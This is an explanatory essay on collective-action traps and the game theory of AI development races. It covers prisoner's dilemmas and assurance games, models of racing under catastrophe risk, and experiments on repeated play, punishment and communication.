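# Historical escapes from collective-action traps and their lessons for AI competition

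## What a collective-action trap is and what counts as an escape

In a collective-action trap, each actor makes the choice that is best for itself, but the result is worse for all of them than one they could reach together. Fishing crews fall into one when each boat profits from every extra catch while the fleet as a whole depletes the fish stock. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies described a similar situation in their own industry (Fortune, 2026). They signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

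Users of shared pastures, fishing nations, nuclear powers, bank regulators, tax authorities, employers and athletes have all faced traps of this kind. Some escaped, at least partly or for a while, while others signed agreements that collapsed. We can draw lessons for AI from their experience only if we know what kept them in the trap and what would count as escaping it.

A race to the bottom is a trap in which rivals keep lowering a standard, such as safety, wages, tax or capital, to gain on one another. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson defined a public good as one that "cannot feasibly be withheld from the others in that group" once any member has it. Clean air is the usual example. People who enjoy such a good without contributing to it are free riding. A common-pool resource, such as a cod fishery, is also hard to fence off, but each user's catch leaves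 less for the rest, whereas breathing clean air does not. Restraint in a dangerous race is a public good. If one company holds back a risky product, its competitors and their customers are safer too, but that company alone loses the sales.

### Why both players race

The smallest collective-action trap is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players. Each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep quiet than if both confess. Most accounts, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians who tried it out on colleagues in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. Albert Tucker later invented the story about the prisoners for an audience of psychologists.

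Put two companies, A and B, in place of the suspects. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or to race. Four payoffs cover everything that can happen to a player: T for racing alone, R for mutual restraint, P for mutual racing and S for restraint alone. (The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker.) With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the game looks like this, A's payoff first in each cell:

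| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 5 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Neither company can fix this alone, because a company that switches to restraint while the other keeps racing drops from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this outcome, where no player can gain by changing course alone, a Nash equilibrium.

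Trust does not help here, because confidence that the rival will hold back makes racing more attractive. A would gain 2 by racing (5 instead of 3) if it were certain that B would hold back, but only 1 if it were certain that B would race. Better information about the rival's motives does not help either, because each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that racing is the better choice.

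Any numbers in the order T > R > P > S give the same result for a single play, but their sizes matter when the game is repeated. With these numbers, steady restraint beats taking turns at racing alone, because 3 is more than the average of 5 and 0. Whether AI companies' payoffs fall in that order is an empirical question. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but a company that valued mutual restraint above racing alone would be in an assurance game, where restraint is the best reply to restraint.

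### Hardin's pasture and Olson's large groups

*The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), illustrates a trap with many players, using the example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin scored at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing because all the herders share the damage. The herder therefore gains by adding that animal, and then another. Because every other herder has the same incentive, Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

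In Hardin's figures, an extra animal brings in 1 and does damage of 1, which leaves the group no worse off. A tragedy requires the damage to exceed the gain. Suppose the pasture is nearly full, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 but reduces the grazing of ten herders by a total of 2. The owner bears a tenth of that loss, 0.2, and comes out 0.8 ahead. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 but loses ten times 0.2, and so ends up 1 worse off than before. The trap exists whenever the total damage from an extra animal is larger than the owner's gain but smaller than that gain multiplied by the number of users, so more users widen the range. A single owner of the whole field would bear the full loss of 2 and wouldn't add the animal, which is why Hardin accepted private property as one way out, though he thought it unjust.

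Air and water are harder to divide into private plots, so for these Hardin wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". By coercion he meant ordinary measures such as taxes and parking meters. He thought appeals to conscience would not work, because a voluntary tax favors people who have no conscience.

In the payoff table, coercion amounts to a fine on racing. Any fine above 2 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. With a fine of 2.5, racing against a restrained rival yields 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 for holding back, and racing against a racing rival yields −1.5, less than the 0 for holding back. A fine of 1.5 makes holding back the better reply to a racing rival (0 against −0.5), but against a restrained rival, racing still yields 3.5 and holding back only 3. A penalty that is too small can therefore leave a temptation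 to race when everyone else is complying, which is when an agreement is most exposed to it.

Hardin's claim is narrower than his most famous line suggests. He argued that ruin follows if nobody changes the rules, and he later said he should have put the word "unregulated" in his paper's title. He left open how people stuck in a trap get together to impose coercion on themselves.

Olson had already given a discouraging answer to that. He started with a market of many small firms that would all like a higher price. Each firm still gains by selling more as long as the price exceeds the cost of one more unit. All of them therefore expand, the price drops, and the whole industry earns less (if buyers don't take up much of the extra supply). A firm that foresees this and cuts its own output only does worse, because the price falls anyway and it has less to sell. The firms could ask the government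 to prop up the price, but they would have to organize and pay for a lobby. That raises the same problem, because getting the government to use coercion is also a public good. Each firm would get the price support whether or not it had paid toward the campaign, so each waits for the others to pay.

Olson concluded from this that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone forces them to or they get a separate benefit for contributing. He added that this holds even when the members agree unanimously about the goal and how to reach it. This is a problem for anyone who puts much hope in petitions, because a thousand signatures for a slowdown show only that the signers share a goal, which Olson's argument already assumes.

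Olson argued that a member of a large group need not fear that others will stop contributing if he does, because nobody will notice one missing contribution. His best evidence was that no major state in modern history had managed to support itself on voluntary payments, even though governments can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and supply law and order that everyone needs. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalled that this argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

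Together, these arguments seem to make races to the bottom inevitable. Each rival is better off racing, more rivals make the problem worse, and the obvious remedy is subject to the same trap. In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2026), the consultant Ali Dasdan gives a recent version of this argument. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors, a choice that harms the others, a higher payoff for defecting whatever the rest do, an outcome worse for everyone than cooperation, and obstacles to enforcement. Dasdan argues that AI development meets these conditions if its payoffs are ranked in the required order. He also scores the governance of transformative AI as a harder case than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs, using an index he describes as heuristic.

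The reasoning is sound, but it rests on strong premises. The players choose only once, cannot bind themselves, and face fixed payoffs. In Olson's case, the group is also so large that no one sees who has dropped out. Olson himself exempted small groups, in which he expected some voluntary action, though usually less than the members would want. If one member gains enough to pay for the good alone, the group may not need the others to contribute at all. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, are few and watch one another closely. Having few players doesn't by itself prevent racing, since both players in the table above race. But it does let them see a breach and respond to it, which matters when the game lasts more than one round. Dasdan proves an exact condition under which the threat of a lasting return to racing keeps everyone restrained.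 Even Flood and Dresher's two colleagues, who played a hundred rounds in 1950, did not race throughout. John Nash, the mathematician after whom the equilibrium is named, correctly pointed out that this did not refute the logic of a single round, but most real rivalries last longer than that.

### The test of an escape

One real escape would refute the claim that collective-action traps are inescapable, so the criteria for an escape should be strict. A group has escaped if its members moved away from the behavior that competition was producing, the change lasted, and it did not happen only because the incentive to race had disappeared.

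An escape requires changed behavior, so agreements in which rivals promise to do what they were going to do anyway don't count. A ban on a weapon that no army wants is easy to sign and keep, so perfect compliance is very weak evidence that the ban changed anything. Judging whether an agreement changed behavior requires estimating what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The best substitutes are the same actors' conduct before the agreement and the conduct of similar actors who never joined.

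An escape has probably lasted long enough to count if the parties kept restraining themselves even when they had a strong incentive to stop, whether because of a jump in prices, a new technology, or a change of government. This is a better guide than a fixed number of years, because no single number suits both a fishing season and a missile program.

A fleet that stops hunting whales because none are left, or because customers have switched to another oil, has not escaped a collective-action trap. Herders who vote to fine one another have escaped, even though fines also remove the incentive to race, because they removed it themselves. A change does not count as an escape if it came from outside and would have ended the race without effort by anyone in it. Many cases are mixed, such as when a cheap substitute appears just as negotiations succeed. In those cases, the agreement often sped up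 a change that was already under way.

An escape can also be full, partial or temporary. In a full escape, nearly all the rivals restrain the harmful conduct and end up near the 3 in the table. A partial escape covers only some of the rivals or some of the conduct, as when boat owners accept a limit on the number of boats and then build bigger ones. They may still be better off than at 1. In a temporary escape, rivals hold back for a time against their own immediate interest and then go back to racing. Even a temporary escape is informative, because the reasoning for a single round implies that nobody would hold back at all.

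A collection of escapes has a flaw that no amount of care with definitions will fix. People remember and study successes more than failures. A working institution has an office, an archive and members to interview, while talks that went nowhere may leave a few letters, and a village that ruined its pasture may not be there any more when the researcher arrives. Imagine that 100 groups fall into traps and 10 get out. Scholars write up 8 of the 10 escapes and 9 of the 90 failures. A reader of that literature would find 8 escapes in 17 cases and put the odds at nearly one in two, when the true figure is one in ten. (There is some bias in the other direction as well. A problem that neighbors settled early with a quiet word may never have looked like a trap to anybody.)

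The same flaw affects explanations. Even if every escape on a list had inspectors, the inspectors may not explain the escapes, because groups that stayed in the trap may have had them too. Finding out whether inspectors made a difference requires comparing the escapes with those groups. A list of escapes can therefore show that getting out is possible and how particular groups managed it, but it is little help in estimating how often groups succeed or how likely the next one is to succeed.

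Rivals have tried to escape these traps in several ways, which overlap a good deal. They have changed the payoffs with fines or rewards, relied on repeated play so that a breach now would hurt the violator later, and monitored one another. They have also limited who may take part, divided the gains so that each party had a reason to stay, and submitted to binding rules. Sometimes one powerful actor led and the rest followed, and sometimes the members penalized those who stayed out.

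## Is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

In an assurance game, each side does best to show restraint if the other does, and to race if the other races. Of the four payoffs, R is larger than T, and P is larger than S. The game is also commonly called the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Hunters wait for the stag if they trust the others to do the same, and otherwise go after a hare.

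The prisoner's dilemma also has P above S, but a player certain that its rival will hold back would still race in that game, whereas in an assurance game it would hold back too. An agreement therefore needs enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, while in an assurance game it only has to make each side confident enough that the other will keep to it. Inspections and open communication might achieve that without an authority strong enough to punish a superpower.

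*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause provided that all his competitors joined it. He replied, "I think so," as a player in an assurance game would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", which is the concern of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. These remarks don't settle which game the companies are in, because a company gives up nothing by making them in either game.

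### How a risk of disaster changes the payoffs

Take the earlier payoffs again (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), and suppose that racing causes a disaster with probability d, which wipes out whatever the racer would have gained. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − d) on average. This is less than the 3 for mutual restraint once d exceeds 0.4. Mutual racing is worth 1 − d, which is still more than the 0 for restraint alone. With d = 0.5, the table becomes:

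| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Neither company would now break a truce, but neither would stop first, because its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0 if it stopped alone. With d = 0.5, A does better by holding back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. That threshold falls as the danger rises, from about 69% at d = 0.45 to about 17% at d = 0.7.

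A real disaster could cost a company far more than its winnings. If it inflicts a further loss L on both companies, restraint becomes a company's best reply to its rival's restraint once the risk d exceeds 2/(5 + L). For L = 15, that threshold is 10%. But a large shared loss gives a company no reason to stop while its rival keeps racing, because it would face the same risk of that loss if it stopped. That changes only if a second racer makes the disaster more likely.

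Each company acts on the risk it believes in, and the true risk affects its choice only by shaping that belief. Suppose A puts d at 0.6 and B puts it at 0.2. For B, racing alone is worth 4, so B races whatever A does. A would prefer a truce, but if it knows what B believes, it expects B to race. Racing is then worth 0.4 to A, and holding back is worth 0. One optimist is therefore enough to make both companies race, even if the pessimist is right. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the role of beliefs explicit by letting readers enter their own probability of doom.

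### Races that unfold over time

In the first formal model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), each team chooses only once how much safety to give up for speed, so there is no such back-and-forth. As *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) explains, each team starts with some capability, and its performance is that capability minus the safety it chooses. The team with the best performance wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how much safety the winner chose.

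The model's most surprising result was that the danger rises among bitter rivals as they learn more about one another's capabilities, because teams that discover they are closely matched cut corners. Emery and colleagues found that this holds only when a small lead is nearly certain to decide the race. If luck plays a larger part, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) then modeled a race over time in which waiting lets the players learn more. In an earlier version of that work, a wide gap between rivals raised the risk of disaster when their enmity was high and lowered it when their enmity was low.

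*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models a race in which rivals can respond to each other throughout. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot strike while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, disaster can strike at any time, at a rate (the hazard) that stays level or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

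Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Two firms that pace move along the threshold together at speed g. If both race, each speeds up by 1 − g, which raises its profit growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one speeds up, its profit growth rate rises by (1 − g)α. Whether racing is worthwhile depends on how these gains compare with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing forever from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

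With α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs divide the possibilities as follows:

| Equilibria | Effective hazard if g = 0.5 | Effective hazard if g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | below 0.5 | below 0.1 |
| Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Only pacing | above 1 | above 0.2 |

In the top row, each firm earns more if both race than if both pace, so racing isn't a trap for them, although it may be very dangerous for everyone else.

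The middle row is an assurance game played over time. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm starts slightly ahead. If the leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader's payoff is 0.340, just below the 0.345 it gets by racing on. If the rival slows down once it has caught up, the same formulas give the leader 0.370. Slowing down is therefore worth trying if the leader puts the chance of that response above about one in six. A failed attempt lowers the leader's payoff only slightly here because the leader can start racing again.

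Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. Firms that keep pace with a fast-moving threshold still improve quickly, so they gain little by breaking away. In the table, with a constant hazard of 0.3, racing is the only equilibrium when g is 0.5 and pacing is the only one when g is 0.9. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which favors racing, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the first if the hazard rises at a steady or slowing rate as the gap grows. Even then, safety research can't guarantee pacing, because racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1 if the hazard rises in proportion to the gap. And if safety starts too far behind, the leader races on even when both firms follow the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

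This analysis assumes that each firm sees what the other is doing. If a firm's new models stay hidden until it deploys them, it can race undetected until then and gain a lead that its rival cannot erase. At intermediate risk, pacing then survives only if the delay before detection is short enough. With a longer delay, both firms would still prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing, but each would race anyway, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

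The outcome also depends on how much firms trust each other. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and each suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At an intermediate level, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria, and when trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that would have stopped unconditionally may instead wait for proof that the other has stopped.

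The results of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* depend on strong assumptions. Both firms agree on the hazard and know exactly where the safety threshold lies, which no real developer does. The threshold also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, whereas real AI companies do much of the safety research themselves and could neglect it while racing. The firms care only about their own profits, which makes pacing harder to sustain than if they also cared about harm to others.

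### What people do in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 340 online participants play such a race in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

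The payoffs within a single round are not those of a prisoner's dilemma. Playing unsafe pays more whatever the other does, but two unsafe players also get 2 points each, against 1 each for two safe players. Game theorists call this game Deadlock. The dilemma appears only when the prize and the risk are included. For players who make the same choice in every round, the researchers' formulas give these average payoffs for a whole race:

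| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 |

At maximum risks of 60% and 90%, this is an assurance game, and always playing safe together is by far the best of the four outcomes. Yet participants chose unsafe development in about 56% of their decisions after the first round in both treatments, and in 64% at a maximum risk of 10%. One likely reason is that players could mix safe and unsafe moves, and a single unsafe move can be tempting even when an all-out race is not. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it.

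The data supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and participants' general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% treatment later. Their more interesting findings came from exploratory analysis, which is better at suggesting hypotheses than confirming them. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were roughly twice as high after a rival had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect applied to rounds after both had played safe, and it was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices. The experiment also did not include shared harm, because the setback affected only a winner who had taken risks.

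*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for humans. Most models kept to a narrow range of behavior, while the human players varied widely. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human participants in this game, and neither group's play is much evidence of how an AI company's board would act.

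### Which game are companies and states in?

The case for an assurance game is strongest for states racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing are self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a state that put its own survival first would have good reason to fear a race, because racing could provoke a great-power war or end in a loss of control over the AI. A race could also undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that the two sides face a trust problem and would both do better to cooperate.

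In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how bad a disaster would have to be for this to hold. (Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.) In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. Armstrong and his colleagues had not allowed C to exceed the value of winning, which left out cases where states fear disaster more than losing.

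In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, where even small advantages count for a lot, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize for winning lowers both cutoffs. The 15% figure is an estimate drawn from surveys of AI researchers. The states in the model choose only once. The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe. These show growing concern, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing the race.

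Other researchers classify the race differently or say that the answer varies. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, gives one answer in its title, but Roussel and colleagues describe the paper's model as bridging the two views by accounting for beliefs about costs and timelines. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding cumulative existential risk to a race game could create the conditions for cooperation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Companies could well be playing both games at once, willing to match one another's safety tests but not to give up a lead.

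The case for an assurance game is weakest when players disagree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states see the same cost, and they leave differing beliefs to future work. As the example with one optimist showed, a single player who thinks the risk is low can turn an assurance game into a race. Some players may also accept that the technology is dangerous but expect to handle it safely themselves. They would still see nearly the full value in racing alone, and their main fear would be a careless rival's victory. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes that passage to dispute his side of the debate.

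Unequal positions cause a similar problem. Suppose one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both moved at the same speed. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the leader then pauses and the laggard races when costs are between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader has little to gain from cutting corners, but the laggard has no other real chance of winning.

Companies can also leave others to bear much of the harm they cause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each bear only part of the danger their own speed adds. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to research, the same period would take 69 months, with a 4% chance. The racing figures are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the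 comparison is an illustration, not a forecast. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the safety benefit is lost.

In Gan's model, each company commits to a fixed level of research. The companies would all gain from a common limit but do not keep to one on their own, even though the risk is very high, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so they can sustain restraint whenever both do better by pacing than by racing and each can see the other's progress soon enough. Whether rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game therefore depends on how quickly they can react as well as on the size of the danger.

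Even Gan's common limit protects only the companies' own stakes, because it leaves out losses to everyone else. In the worked example, a company that loses only its winnings in a disaster prefers mutual restraint to racing alone once the risk exceeds 40%. If it also had to bear a further loss of 15, that threshold would fall to 10%. When the public bears the further loss instead and the risk is between 10% and 40%, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting each other to hold back will not stop them from racing. The gap between the two thresholds is smaller for a disaster that would also kill the companies' leaders, provided they believe it could happen.

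## Repeated play, punishment and communication in experiments

Two companies that don't trust each other may still hold back if they expect to go on competing, because if one stops, its rival can respond by doing the same. How well this threat works depends on how much the companies care about later rounds and how quickly they can detect a breach.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

In the same prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), each company could hold back until the other races, then race forever, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. Each round counts δ times as much as the one before it, with δ between 0 and 1. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the game will end. If the game has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round, δ can be at most 0.9.

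A company that always holds back gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A company that breaks ranks gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as a breach if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At δ = 0.8, for example, restraint is worth 15 and a breach only 9.

This assumes that the rival sees the breach at once and responds in the next round. If the violator instead collects 5 for k rounds before the rival can respond, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5, meaning that the first round of retaliation must count at least half as much as today's round. A detection lag of four rounds therefore requires a δ of about 0.84. At δ = 0.8, a breach with that lag is worth 16.8, which is more than the 15 for restraint. If a race has a 5% chance of ending each month and the companies are otherwise perfectly patient, restraint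 can survive a lag of 13 months, but only three months if the monthly chance is 20%.

If both companies know which round is last, the threat of retaliation no longer deters racing. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both race in it. Neither then has anything to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A prize that ends the game has a similar effect. At δ = 0.9, permanent mutual restraint is worth 30. If a single breach could win lasting dominance worth more than that, the threat of later punishment would not prevent it, because the game would end before the punishment could happen.

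Noisy observation can also end cooperation. If false alarms occur in 5% of rounds, two companies that both play grim trigger, meaning they stop cooperating permanently after the first apparent breach, have only a 36% chance of still cooperating after 20 rounds. They can forgive an occasional bad signal, but this also weakens the deterrent against small breaches.

Even when δ is high enough, a company needs some confidence that its rival will start by holding back. If the only options are grim trigger and racing throughout, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. At δ = 0.6, a company should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to play grim trigger, and at δ = 0.75 that threshold falls to 20%.

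### What people do when the game repeats

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, a random draw with known odds decided after each round whether the pair would play another. When a game ended, participants started a new one with a different partner, so they could learn from one game to the next.

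By their seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round if δ was high enough to sustain cooperation, compared with 14% if it was not. The condition is therefore much better at predicting failure than success. The cooperation rate was 56% in games where cooperating was also the better choice against a partner with a 50% chance of defecting throughout, which requires a δ of at least 0.6 for the payoffs used here. Some of these games still had little cooperation, and rates were high only when conditions were very favorable.

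In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), participants cooperated more, as expected, when the game ended at random than when they knew the number of rounds, although both kinds of game lasted equally long on average. In games of known length, cooperation typically starts well above zero and collapses near the end, whereas pure backward reasoning from the last round predicts no cooperation at all.

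Noise reduced cooperation less than grim trigger would suggest, because people adjusted to it. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that participants who saw only imperfect signals were more likely to wait for a second or third bad signal before retaliating, or to resume cooperating after they had retaliated. In one experiment, the computer reversed one choice in eight, and players cooperated about as much as one would expect without errors. In another, where partners saw only whether their joint project had succeeded, much of the early cooperation had disappeared by the last round.

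### Paying to punish free riders

In a two-player game, a player can punish a rival by racing. This works poorly in a larger group, because it also hurts everyone who kept to the agreement. Experimenters study this problem with the public-goods game. In a common version, each of four players gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared project. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

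In repeated public goods experiments, people usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 such experiments in which 73% of players gave nothing in the final round. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people will contribute if others do, but want to give a little less than the others, so the average contribution keeps falling.

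Fehr and Gächter gave 112 students a way to respond. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce their earnings. One punishment point cost 1 token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round, and further points cost progressively more. Every group played ten rounds with this option and ten without it. In groups whose membership stayed the same, the results were:

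| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Average contribution, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Purely selfish players would not have paid to punish, at least in the final round, when it could bring them no future benefit. Yet contributions also rose, from 3.7 to 11.5 on average, when the computer reshuffled the groups after every round. In a separate questionnaire, students reported strong anger at free riders, which is a plausible motive for punishing them. Anger would also explain why players paid to punish when, on Olson's reasoning, each should have left the cost to the others.

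Punishment raised earnings only after several rounds. In the first round, groups with the punishment option earned about 40% less than they did without it. The stable groups were earning more with the option by the fourth round and about 20% more by the tenth, once the threat of punishment was credible and players rarely had to carry it out. The reshuffled groups needed nine rounds to break even. In a shorter game, punishment might have reduced total earnings.

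### When punishment backfires

Players can also punish the people who contribute most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran nearly the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, this time letting a player pay 1 token to reduce someone else's earnings by 3. In Boston, players almost exclusively punished those who gave less than they did, and contributions averaged 18.0 tokens out of 20. In Athens and Muscat, players often punished people who had given at least as much as they had, and contributions averaged 5.7 tokens in Athens and 9.9 in Muscat. In five of the 16 cities, the punishment option did not significantly raise contributions.

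Revenge explains part of this punishment of cooperators. Players who had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperators in the next round, although they did not know who had punished them. Such punishment was also more common in countries where citizens were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging and where the rule of law was weaker. These correlations are weak evidence about causes, because there was only one group of students per city. Still, sanctions worked worst where courts were weakest, which casts doubt on the idea that private sanctions can simply replace weak courts.

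*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) examined when punishment helps by varying 14 features of the game at once, including its length, the size of the group and whether players could chat. It tested 360 sets of conditions, half with punishment and half without, on 7,100 people recruited online. Most earlier experiments changed one or two features at a time, which makes it hard to tell how much each feature matters or whether its effect depends on the others.

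Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money in the first wave of games and from 74% to 82% in the second, but its costs exceeded the gain. Average welfare fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. The fall in the second wave narrowly missed statistical significance.

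The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, which repeated each of 20 pairs of conditions several times, punishment raised welfare from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best case and lowered it from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst. The best and worst of 20 results are always partly due to chance, and the researchers' estimate implies that only about a third of the variation reflected real differences between conditions. That is still enough variation to rule out a general answer to whether punishment works.

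Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of how well groups did with punishment, and was more than three times as important in the researchers' statistical model as any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. The option to reward others also helped. The cost and severity of punishment hardly affected the predictions. This is surprising, because in the payoff table for two companies the size of the fine decided whether it worked. One difference is that the fine in the table was automatic, whereas the players in these experiments had to decide whom to punish and could get it wrong.

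### Talking, and the size of the group

Communication greatly increases cooperation in experiments, although in theory it should make no difference in a single prisoner's dilemma, where breaking a promise carries no penalty. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found an average increase of about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk was more cooperative than about 84% of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46), so a summit may achieve more than an exchange of open letters.

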